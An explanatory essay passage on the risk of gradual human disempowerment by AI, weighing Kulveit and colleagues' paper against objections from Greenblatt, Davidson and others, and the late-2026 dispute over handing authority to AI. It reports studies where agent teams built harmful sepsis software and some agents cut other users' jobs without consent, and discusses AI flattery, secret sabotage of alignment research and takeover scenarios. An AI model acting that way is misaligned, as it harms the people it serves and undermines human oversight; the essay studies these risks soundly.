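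But the campaigns were mostly about electricity, water, noise, emissions and the cost of infrastructure. A company that paid for its own power station and recycled its water might satisfy many of its neighbours, while AI continued to replace workers and advise ministers. Most of the limits were also temporary, and a developer could build in another county or country. The limits would slow AI significantly only if so many places adopted them that developers ran short of suitable sites.

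The people who voted for these limits also still had jobs, paid taxes and lived in states that needed them. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what voters could do after AI had taken over most work. Laws that kept people in charge of hiring, benefits or military decisions and survived several years of competition from places without such laws would be much better evidence that legal limits can slow the losses over the long term.

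### What could be done

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response, starting with measurement. Governments could track the economy by the share of income that goes to workers, how much wealth AI systems control and how many important business decisions they make. For culture, researchers could measure how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI. In politics, they could track how often AI drafts laws and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

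Such figures would need careful interpretation. If an official signs every recommendation an AI makes, the records show a human decision each time. Counting how often officials overrule the AI, and how often those decisions stand, would be more informative. A measure also needs a baseline, because people have never had full control of these systems. Even today, a large majority that wanted to close a particular data centre might not be able to do so quickly, because its owner has legal rights.

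The second response is to limit AI's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of property, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work. Kulveit and colleagues regard these limits as "stopgaps". Each limit means forgoing something valuable, such as cheaper goods or faster decisions, and the more people forgo, the more tempted they are to evade or repeal it. A rule that only people may approve loans, for example, becomes harder to defend once banks abroad use AI to approve them in a second.

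Strengthening people's influence would avoid some of this drawback. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. A tenant's delegate, for example, could read every planning proposal in her city and object on her behalf. If the delegate was loyal to her, this might let her keep up with decisions she would otherwise never hear about. They also suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, though they expect this to become more expensive as AI advances.

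The last proposal from Kulveit and colleagues is research into how to keep whole systems serving people when AI does most of the work inside them. It would draw on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. They expect the remedies that governments could adopt soonest to lose their effect. This one could last, but it is the least developed. Duvenaud has called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on AI systems that betray people.

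### Whether the problem can wait

Davidson doubts that people need to solve all this in advance. In a sudden takeover, the danger might become obvious only when it was too late to act, and powerful opponents would be working to prevent a response. A gradual loss would give people time to study it as it happened, with help from much better AI than they have now. He also thinks that if everyone faced absolute disempowerment, they would have an overwhelming incentive to stop it.

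Davidson's argument is strongest for losses that people can see. The data centre campaigns grew from a few local disputes to a statewide pause in New York, though nobody had planned the response years earlier, and a sharp fall in wages would surely provoke a larger reaction. The argument is weaker for relative disempowerment, which could happen while incomes rise. When Duvenaud pointed out that political leaders already regularly listen to bad advisers, Davidson accepted that AI advisers might fail to give enough warning of a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

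Early warning doesn't guarantee an early response either. Jedlička mentions fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after economies already depended on them. Governments have had strong evidence of the problem for more than 30 years, and better technology has helped, but global emissions were still close to their record high in the mid-2020s.

Whether it is safe to delay a measure depends on whether it would still be possible later. A government can postpone a tax on AI profits until the profits are large, as long as it can still enforce the tax, but it has to train people to do a job before the last person who knows how to do it retires. In the health service example, keeping 500 schedulers would cost a quarter of the old payroll every year, and for most of those years the money would look wasted. Property rights for AI systems are similar, because a government could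 easily refuse them now but might face rich and well-represented opponents if it tried to withdraw them later.

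## Whether AI that does what it is told would prevent the outcome

Kulveit and colleagues deny that building AI that does what people want would be enough to prevent a gradual takeover, even though people could presumably tell such AI not to leave them powerless. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Duvenaud, people could lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

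Christiano and Critch had argued over a similar claim in 2021. Christiano expected that as companies stopped benefiting people, their aligned AI chief executives would notice that events were turning out badly for shareholders and coordinate a change of course. Critch replied with the example of a board that tells its AI chief executive to move much faster, only because other boards are doing the same and they have all failed to agree to slow down. The executive obeys, and makes trade-offs that the board wishes were unnecessary.

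### The case that aligned AI would be enough

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revived the objection in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He said he hadn't yet read the paper in detail, but one of Kulveit's co-authors welcomed the objection, calling it an obvious one that the paper hadn't directly addressed. Greenblatt assumes that each AI system is aligned with a particular person or organisation, which researchers call single-single alignment, and that achieving this takes few resources.

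Greenblatt's argument starts with the advice that an aligned AI could give. Suppose the furniture maker's directors are about to let AI run the company with no way of changing its instructions later. If they ask a capable AI that is aligned with them what will happen, it will tell them that they are about to lose the company. Greenblatt thinks they would then choose a different arrangement. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough, even if they didn't care about humanity and had no agreement with their rivals.

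Like Davidson, Greenblatt doesn't mind if AI makes every business decision, as long as people get to spend the profits. A company exists to benefit its shareholders. They gain nothing from an arrangement that leaves them dead or powerless, and they can vote to change it. Voters have similar power over democratic governments. People could also have AI representatives that understood what these organisations were doing and defended their interests.

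Some organisations might escape human control even if AI were aligned. The rest of the world could take them to court, and if that failed, these organisations would probably still have only part of the world's resources. Greenblatt accepts that many people might be deceived, and he worries about small groups using AI to seize power. He doubts only that everyone would lose control while AI remained aligned.

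He relies partly on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, the idea that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use to gain influence. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the AI spends everything on gaining long-term influence and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, because 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) is roughly 0.09. Its share has grown ninefold, but the loss to people is one-off and they still have most of the influence. The same reasoning applies if some people ignore good advice, since others will follow it and keep their share. But if only 1% of people followed it, humanity would keep some control only through that 1%, which is little comfort to everyone else.

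Another commenter complained that the paper lacked a simple story in which every step was plausible and AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, ended up with power. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues of AI gods, he asked, what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end that?

### Whom the AI would be aligned with

Kulveit thinks Greenblatt overestimates how much control powerful people have even now. In Kulveit's view, a chief executive's or prime minister's own wishes only partly determine what she does. She also serves her institution's need to survive and grow, avoids obviously harming shareholders or citizens, and gives in to whatever pressures she is under. The institution rewards her with money and status, and she may sincerely believe that its interests are her own.

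If he is right, a leader's desire for power may not lead her to keep control of AI. Suppose a minister learns that her department's AI is slipping beyond her control, but that reining it in would cause delays and lose her party the next election. She can stay in office by doing nothing. Greenblatt would answer that an honest adviser could explain exactly what she was giving up. But she might still do nothing if she expected to retire before the loss of control mattered.

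Kulveit also expects most AI to be aligned with institutions, because institutions develop and deploy most of it. Whether an AI is aligned with an institution or a person would matter in ordinary decisions. Suppose a city's housing department uses AI to handle evictions, and the mayor wants to stop them over the winter. An AI aligned with the mayor would stop them. An AI aligned with the department would weigh her wishes against its budget, targets and legal duties, and might continue the evictions. A tenant's AI would argue for letting him stay. All three systems would be doing their jobs, but the mayor would control the outcome only in the first case.

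Greenblatt imagined each person having aligned AI, and Kulveit answered that nobody was seriously trying to align AI with individuals. This is a little too strong, since companies do train chatbots to help individual users, but they also train the chatbots to follow the company's rules when a user wants something else.

National governments would face a harder version of the mayor's problem if, as Kulveit expects, their AI is loyal to the state and not to its leaders. Davidson asked why those leaders wouldn't notice they were losing control and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

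One argument that obedience would not be enough is that the state's purposes may conflict. A co-author of the paper imagined a government deploying a slightly superhuman AI while factions argue over the written principles the AI should follow. Some want it to promote world peace and others want it to put the country first, so the AI gets a muddled mixture of principles, which the factions keep trying to edit. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one part of the power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. This happens without the AI disobeying any instruction, but it depends on a political failure that a constitution or a court might prevent.

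### Whether good advice would be enough

An AI adviser can be honest about a danger and still be no help in averting it. Kulveit illustrated this with a joke in which an adviser tells a citizen that she is losing her influence and that only a massive reform of government would help. The adviser then apologises that it can't assist, because its overseers would regard the plan as an attempt to destabilise the government.

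Advice can also fail because people don't ask for it, or ask the wrong question. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, calls this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that AI that satisfies foolish people's preferences won't make them wise. One example from the discussion was the early months of COVID, when American rules held up testing. If half the officials responsible had asked an AI how to allow more tests, and the other half had asked how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment, the tests might still have been illegal. This is a good objection to relying on advice for decisions that many people have to make together. It matters less for private wealth, since a shareholder with a good adviser can protect her own money even if other shareholders are foolish.

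Greenblatt wasn't sure at first whether the paper's defenders thought people would never get personal AI representatives or thought the representatives wouldn't be enough. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one of Kulveit's co-authors confirmed that it was the second. They thought even fully aligned representatives might be unable to solve important collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. Another co-author said the outcome would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. If it was hard, people might see the outcome coming and still fail to avoid it.

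### The two-team example

One defender of the paper used an imagined contest to argue that teams which kept people in charge would lose. Two teams of people and AI start with their people in charge. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI for the same thing, on condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicted that Team A would survive, but that its people would no longer be in power.

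The prediction depends heavily on the rule that only one team survives. Under that rule, B disappears whether it finishes 0.1% behind or 50% behind. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. If they can, it matters a great deal whether keeping people in charge sets B back once or keeps setting it back. The table applies made-up setbacks to B, which starts with the same power as the other team and would otherwise grow at the same rate.

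| Cost to B of keeping people in charge | B's share after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% of its power, once | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 1% of its power every year | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 1% of its power every week | 37% | 7% | 0.5% |

A one-off loss leaves B almost as strong as A, but a loss of only 1% a week eventually leaves it with almost nothing. Greenblatt expects the loss to be one-off, and said this difference was a likely source of the disagreement.

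Which of them is right depends partly on what being "in charge" involves. If B's people have to understand and approve each important decision, they continually slow B down, and the disadvantage probably grows as AI gets faster. The defender had this in mind, pointing out that a company whose AI can simulate a meeting in seconds won't wait days or weeks for a real one. Greenblatt meant something that would hold B back much less. B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's does, as long as it kept its people alive and eventually used what it gained as they wished. The furniture maker's directors would be in charge in Greenblatt's sense if they could still change the AI's instructions, even though they had stopped reading its plans.

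Greenblatt then worked through a version in which only one company wins. Company A wants power for its AI systems, and company B wants it for people. Either may be up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If aligning AI takes almost no time, B wins nearly half the time. If B must pause for a month to work on alignment, it wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Greenblatt gave that month's work a 50% chance of success, so B wins with its people in charge one time in six.

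Greenblatt's numbers show how large a disadvantage unsolved alignment could be, but they are less reassuring about solved alignment than he suggests. Even without that disadvantage, A still wins half the time. People would be fairly safe only if companies like A were rare, which Greenblatt expects because A's owners would also want to keep their power. The original example avoids this difficulty because A's people ask for power for the team but not for themselves. It therefore assumes what Kulveit was trying to show, that people who lead institutions put the institution first.

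B's people also wanted to be sure of staying in charge, which could slow them down even if their AI was aligned. They would have to test and watch it, while a rival could decide that its own AI seemed aligned and start using it. The defender imagined an honest AI telling its owners that it could build a successor that would beat their competitors but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the owners agreed, and each successor made the same offer, the chance that every system was still aligned after ten rounds would be about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power), even though the first AI would have obeyed its owners and told them the truth.

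A law that bound both teams could change the result. If a government enforced a requirement that every company keep people in charge, A could no longer gain an advantage over B by leaving people out. Countries have no such authority above them, so the contest could move from companies to governments. Between countries, the one-survivor rule fits a war fought until one side is defeated much better than it fits ordinary trade, in which the weaker side usually survives.

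### What counts as misaligned

Davidson objected more broadly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He hadn't heard a version that avoided both and was about as plausible as AI seizing power or people using AI to stage a coup.

One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that this set the bar too high, because a danger can be worth studying without being as likely as the leading ones. Davidson agreed and qualified his wording. The co-author also thought that relying on misaligned AI was hardly a weakness, since current systems are already misaligned. Kulveit rejected Davidson's claim outright, but only for a modest definition of alignment, under which an AI "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wishes without disastrous results. The disagreement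 changes with the definition:

| What "aligned" means | Would it prevent gradual disempowerment? The paper's defenders | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts tolerably | Kulveit: no | Davidson: he would worry much less |
| Everyone has an AI that faithfully represents her | A co-author: not necessarily | Greenblatt: yes, for humanity as a whole |
| AI does what humanity would want after careful reflection | Kulveit: yes | Davidson: yes |

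Part of the dispute is therefore about what "aligned" means. If an AI counts as aligned only when people never end up powerless, aligned AI prevents disempowerment by definition. Byrnes thought Christiano's argument came close to this, because it treated a bad result for a person as proof that her AI had been misaligned. But a person may want to avoid conflict today, keep a belief she cherishes and have a say in the future, and no AI can satisfy all three wishes if they clash. An AI that protected her belief but reduced her future influence would still have followed one of her preferences.

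AI that put people's long-term interests first would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to decide what those interests were. The AI might also have to steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Byrnes noted that this is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping people in control.

Davidson thinks the gradual scenario is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but isn't seeking power, and he doubts that this condition would last. While people were slowly losing influence, developers could put millions of AI systems to work on alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person. If those systems were aligned enough to help, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they were secretly sabotaging the research, the danger would be the familiar one of AI seeking power. The AI might also neither sabotage the research nor care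 whether it succeeds, but Davidson expects people would notice this.

That argument assumes people would choose the best-aligned AI. Davidson himself questioned it when he tried to make the strongest case that gradual disempowerment could happen even with alignment solved. In his story, flattering AI outsells truthful AI, so developers stop offering honest answers about where society is heading, yet come to believe their products are honest. Governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. A few people still have truthful advisers and protect their own wealth, but they own less than 1% of the total and lose every vote.

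He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still much less likely than either of the dangers he considers central. AI has to be truthful in work that people can check, and he thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees of AI companies would also want truthful systems for their own use. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations gives his story some support, because users rated exchanges that could distort their beliefs, values or actions higher than average. Greenblatt's case begins with people asking for honest advice, so it may fail if there is little demand for AI that gives it.

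### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) found that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at reaching business goals but behaved less ethically. This counts against the idea that competition will favour aligned AI.

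A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), investigated the cause. It asked Claude agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to decide how many cases to miss to save money.

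In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the same model. Software built by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from how well the model behaved alone, or from how the team had done on a different task.

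Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on patient data, and more likely to treat the problem as outside their assignment when they saw that the software would harm patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Another AI model rated these behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which might have influenced its ratings. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

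This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from institutions. Each agent did roughly what it was told, and nobody was responsible for the patients. But a simple remedy brought teams on the sepsis task back to about the level of single agents. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone and made one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat.

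The agents in those teams shared an employer, but Greenblatt's AI representatives would work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested an arrangement closer to his, using 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same limited resource, such as computing time or appointments at a full clinic. In some runs each user had a separate agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone.

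The coordinator usually produced better results for the group. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, were 32% and 12%. In larger groups, most agents never acted. When agents arranged a shared meal or trip, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

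GPT and Qwen agents in the computing scenarios also stopped or cut back other users' jobs without their consent, about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging the agents only by the group's output would have rewarded the interference.

These failures look more like poor coordination than unavoidable conflict. In the meal and trip scenarios, agents often placed the order before reading messages that others had already sent. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. More capable AI might not need such instructions, which supports Greenblatt's argument. But Paliskara and colleagues wrote the instructions for all the agents, and they warn that strangers' agents may meet where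 nobody has the authority to instruct them all. A coordinator with that authority could solve the problem, but whoever controlled it would gain power over everyone it served.

Asking AI for advice can create a collective problem if everybody gets the same answer. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. When researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road, and groups of people given the same warning stayed close to an even split.

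The GPT agents reasoned too much alike to solve this problem, although self-interest should have been enough to solve it without any coordination. Greenblatt expects self-interest to solve larger problems in the same way. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

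## Whether a loss of human control would be a catastrophe

People could lose control of their societies and still live well, so Kulveit and colleagues need a separate argument for calling that loss an existential catastrophe. The outcomes they describe range from human extinction, the worst case, to a milder one in which people live comfortably but have little say in decisions. Some critics add that people might hand power to AI on purpose and be glad they did.

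| Outcome | What would have to happen | Why someone might call it a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People die out | People lose the income and legal protection that secure their food, and nobody steps in | Nearly everyone would, except those who think AI successors could make up for the loss |
| People live well but decide little | AI-run institutions keep providing for people they don't need, and people can't win their influence back | Self-government matters for its own sake, or people could have done far more with their future |
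| People hand over power and endorse the result | The AI is trustworthy, people can confirm this before the handoff becomes permanent, and their approval is informed | Self-government matters even to people who freely give it up |

### How lost influence could end in extinction

Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible because the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, and because people need a lot of resources to flourish. They accept that societies run by people have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but argue that those societies still needed people, which left people with some influence. A system that couldn't meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. An economy run by AI could keep growing while people starved.

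The most direct route to catastrophe is absolute disempowerment, with AI-run businesses outbidding people for land and energy. The land people could afford would depend on their share of all spending on land, however rich they were by today's standards. Suppose a tenth of the world's habitable land could feed everyone on a plant-based diet. Suppose also that people spend half their income on land, AI-run businesses spend 5% of theirs, and each side gets land in proportion to what it spends. If people had 10% of the world's income, they would get just over half of the land. With 1% they would get about 9%, slightly less than they needed, and with 0.1% only about 1%.

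People who already own land could still lose it, even though they don't have to outbid anyone. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city, some of them with honest human representatives. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it until even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and rent then uses up their money. Property tax could do the same to a farmer. If her land is worth $500,000 and the rate is 1%, she pays $5,000 a year. If data centres push the price up a hundredfold, she owes $500,000 a year, far more than her crops earn. She could sell for $50 million, but then she would have to buy food and rent a home at the new prices.

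A government could prevent this with a single law, and California has capped increases in the taxable value of property since 1978. Markets could therefore cause extinction only if governments stopped protecting people, or became unable to, and nobody else protected even a small population. One rich owner or AI system that set aside a large island would prevent extinction for as long as the protection lasted. Mass poverty is therefore much more plausible than extinction, though a famine that killed most people would still be a catastrophe by almost any standard.

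Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports hearing people in the AI industry say that human extinction would be acceptable as long as something better replaced humans, though she doubts that many share this view. She quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system.

### Living well without deciding

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would suffer "an enormous loss of human potential" even if their quality of life never fell, because they could no longer direct the economy's resources towards goals they had chosen. They compare people in an economy too fast and complex to understand with cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they can neither comprehend nor influence. They also draw a gentler comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools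 and wider audiences but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Kulveit and colleagues concede that a similar future for human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to correct their culture if it began to harm them.

People who lived comfortably but had no influence would depend on institutions they couldn't punish or replace if those institutions stopped providing for them. Someone who puts no value on self-government could still share this worry about safety. The argument about lost potential would apply even if the institutions stayed generous forever.

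Whether humanity has lost its potential also depends on whose potential counts. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper argued that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled if a single billionaire took over the Earth, killed almost everyone who disagreed with him and lived a rich life served by obedient AI. Another commenter found the idea disgusting. A definition that counts that world as a success, but a peaceful, prosperous world run by AI as an existential catastrophe, depends more on who holds power than on how people live.

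Another commenter took the opposite view, telling Kulveit and colleagues that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Duvenaud compares people who miss out on AI wealth to the English aristocracy. This commenter also cited the aristocracy, which lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but argued that individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off and that most other people gained. AI systems might likewise gain power by trading with people, to the benefit of both. The commenter added that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, and that people think it good when children grow up to pursue their own goals.

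This argument makes two factual assumptions. One is that the law would continue to protect people. The commenter pointed out that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of humanity combined, yet few of us fear that everyone else will rob us. A critic replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats. The commenter's comparison is weak because the people who enforce the law want its protection themselves. AI systems might respect one another's property but not people's, much as colonial governments often denied property rights to the peoples whose land they took.

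The other assumption is that AI systems can have experiences. The commenter argued that it shouldn't matter whether a mind runs on silicon or brain cells. Many people could agree with that and still doubt that current AI systems experience anything. If AI systems can't have experiences, a thriving AI civilisation might contain nobody who benefited from it. Even if they can, their gains would not compensate people who care mainly about what happens to humanity.

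### Handing over power on purpose

Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He considers people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks that once much better decision-makers exist, leaving important decisions to people would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. He also thinks competent and well-motivated AI could increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen.

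Davidson and Kulveit mean somewhat different things by control. Suppose a woman in a taxi lets the driver choose the route. If she can still change the destination, she has control in both senses. If the driver would ignore her but happens to be going where she wants, she has control only in Davidson's sense. Kulveit and colleagues would call her disempowered because she can't influence where she ends up. They and Davidson therefore disagree most about handoffs that people couldn't reverse.

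In an essay that Teslo quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that the AI was fully aligned, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented.

An example with made-up scores shows how much depends on the first of those questions. Suppose a voter gives 70 points out of 100 to a future that people control, 100 to one run by trustworthy AI and 0 to one run by untrustworthy AI. She should favour a permanent handoff only if she is more than 70% sure that the AI is trustworthy. If she is 80% sure, handing over now is worth 80 points on average. But if ten more years of testing would produce an AI she was 95% sure of, and the delay took only 2 points off the score,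 waiting would be worth 93. So someone who shared Davidson's values could still want to wait, unless keeping people in charge for those ten years was very dangerous.

Another voter might value self-government so much that she gives only 60 points to a future run by trustworthy AI. No test of the AI's reliability would persuade her to hand over power, because she would object even if the AI were reliable.

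Even if the AI is trustworthy, it is difficult for people to consent to a permanent handoff of control. A voter who regrets her choice of president can choose again a few years later, but a permanent handoff would bind everyone, including those who voted against it and those born afterwards. People's approval after the handoff would prove little if AI had spent years shaping their beliefs, which is the danger Kulveit sees in AI-made culture.

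### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). She cited people familiar with internal discussions and didn't say how many employees held the view.

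The article also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said that society would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, that AI systems might lead research and give orders to human scientists, and that AI might one day distribute an economy's resources, perhaps according to values derived from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

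Executives at rival companies took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they were building much the same products as Anthropic. Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does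 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei.

Amodei mainly argued that Axios had confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover everything he had said, because an AI system that distributed a whole economy's resources would do much of what governments do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

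The distinction also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment. The imaginary furniture maker gave AI only tasks, and no one decided that AI should govern the company. Castro's article quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who has a similar fear that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. People could reach that point even if every AI company opposed a formal handover.

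Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable at best, since AI systems already make some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it was reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. He also cited Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is an impression, not a survey result, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published it.

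### Whether people should keep decisions that AI makes better

Some of the people Axios described compare handoff to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This argument depends on results, so evidence could strengthen or defeat it.

Another argument for human oversight is about responsibility. If an AI system made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors, the case for letting it decide would be stronger, but it might still be unclear who should answer for the deaths it caused. A hospital might prevent more deaths and keep someone responsible by letting the AI choose treatments while a doctor reviewed and answered for its choices. That would work only as long as the doctor understood enough to overrule the AI.

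Many people who expect a handoff don't want one. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that a permanent loss of human power wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction more.

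Mowshowitz agrees that handover is a bad plan but complains that its opponents have no better one. Every alternative he knows of seems worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. He thinks most AI companies reject handover, speak vaguely about democracy and hope that a solution will turn up. If he is right, the companies' statements of principle are a poor guide to what they would do under pressure from competitors.

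Ball rejects both the outcome and the forecast. He argued that if someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than has occurred. He said he could be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete companies run by people, in which case many of liberalism's basic principles might have to "go out the window".

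## How likely researchers think it is, and why their estimates differ

Ball rejected a forecast as well as an outcome, so he disagrees with others in the industry partly about probability. Many researchers have estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but almost none of their estimates are about gradual disempowerment.

### What the best-known numbers are about

| Who | When | Event | Time span | Estimate |
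|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Duvenaud | August 2025 | Loss of almost everything he values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | Quoted in September 2026 | "Doom", which he didn't define | None given | No number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |

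Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his figure in a public reply to a departing colleague, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A second Axios article lists the views of Hinton, Amodei and LeCun without time spans. Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had said on BBC radio that his range covered the next 30 years.

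Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction. By their measure, a world in which people lived comfortably but decided nothing would count as a good result. Amodei's range, which he gave in a podcast interview, covers a broader set of risks, including misuse of AI, conflict between countries and society's failure to cope, as well as faults in the AI itself. Some kinds of gradual disempowerment might be among them, but he didn't say how much of the total they made up.

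Duvenaud is the only person in the table who has written a paper on the gradual scenario, but his number isn't specific to it either. Wiblin asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual loss of control, and he gave one total for both. That total would be difficult to divide because he expects a gradual loss to lead to a faster takeover. His "doom" includes outcomes in which not everyone dies, such as one where people survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

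Duvenaud's estimate of the probability of "doom" also depends heavily on his values. He thinks competition will probably replace people with beings that care about growth and little else. Wiblin asked what his estimate would be if he considered a lively future full of such beings good. Duvenaud said it would fall to 5% or 10%, which is roughly the chance he gives to a single permanent ruler imposing the wrong values on everyone. That is about a tenth of his original estimate, with the same forecast of events.

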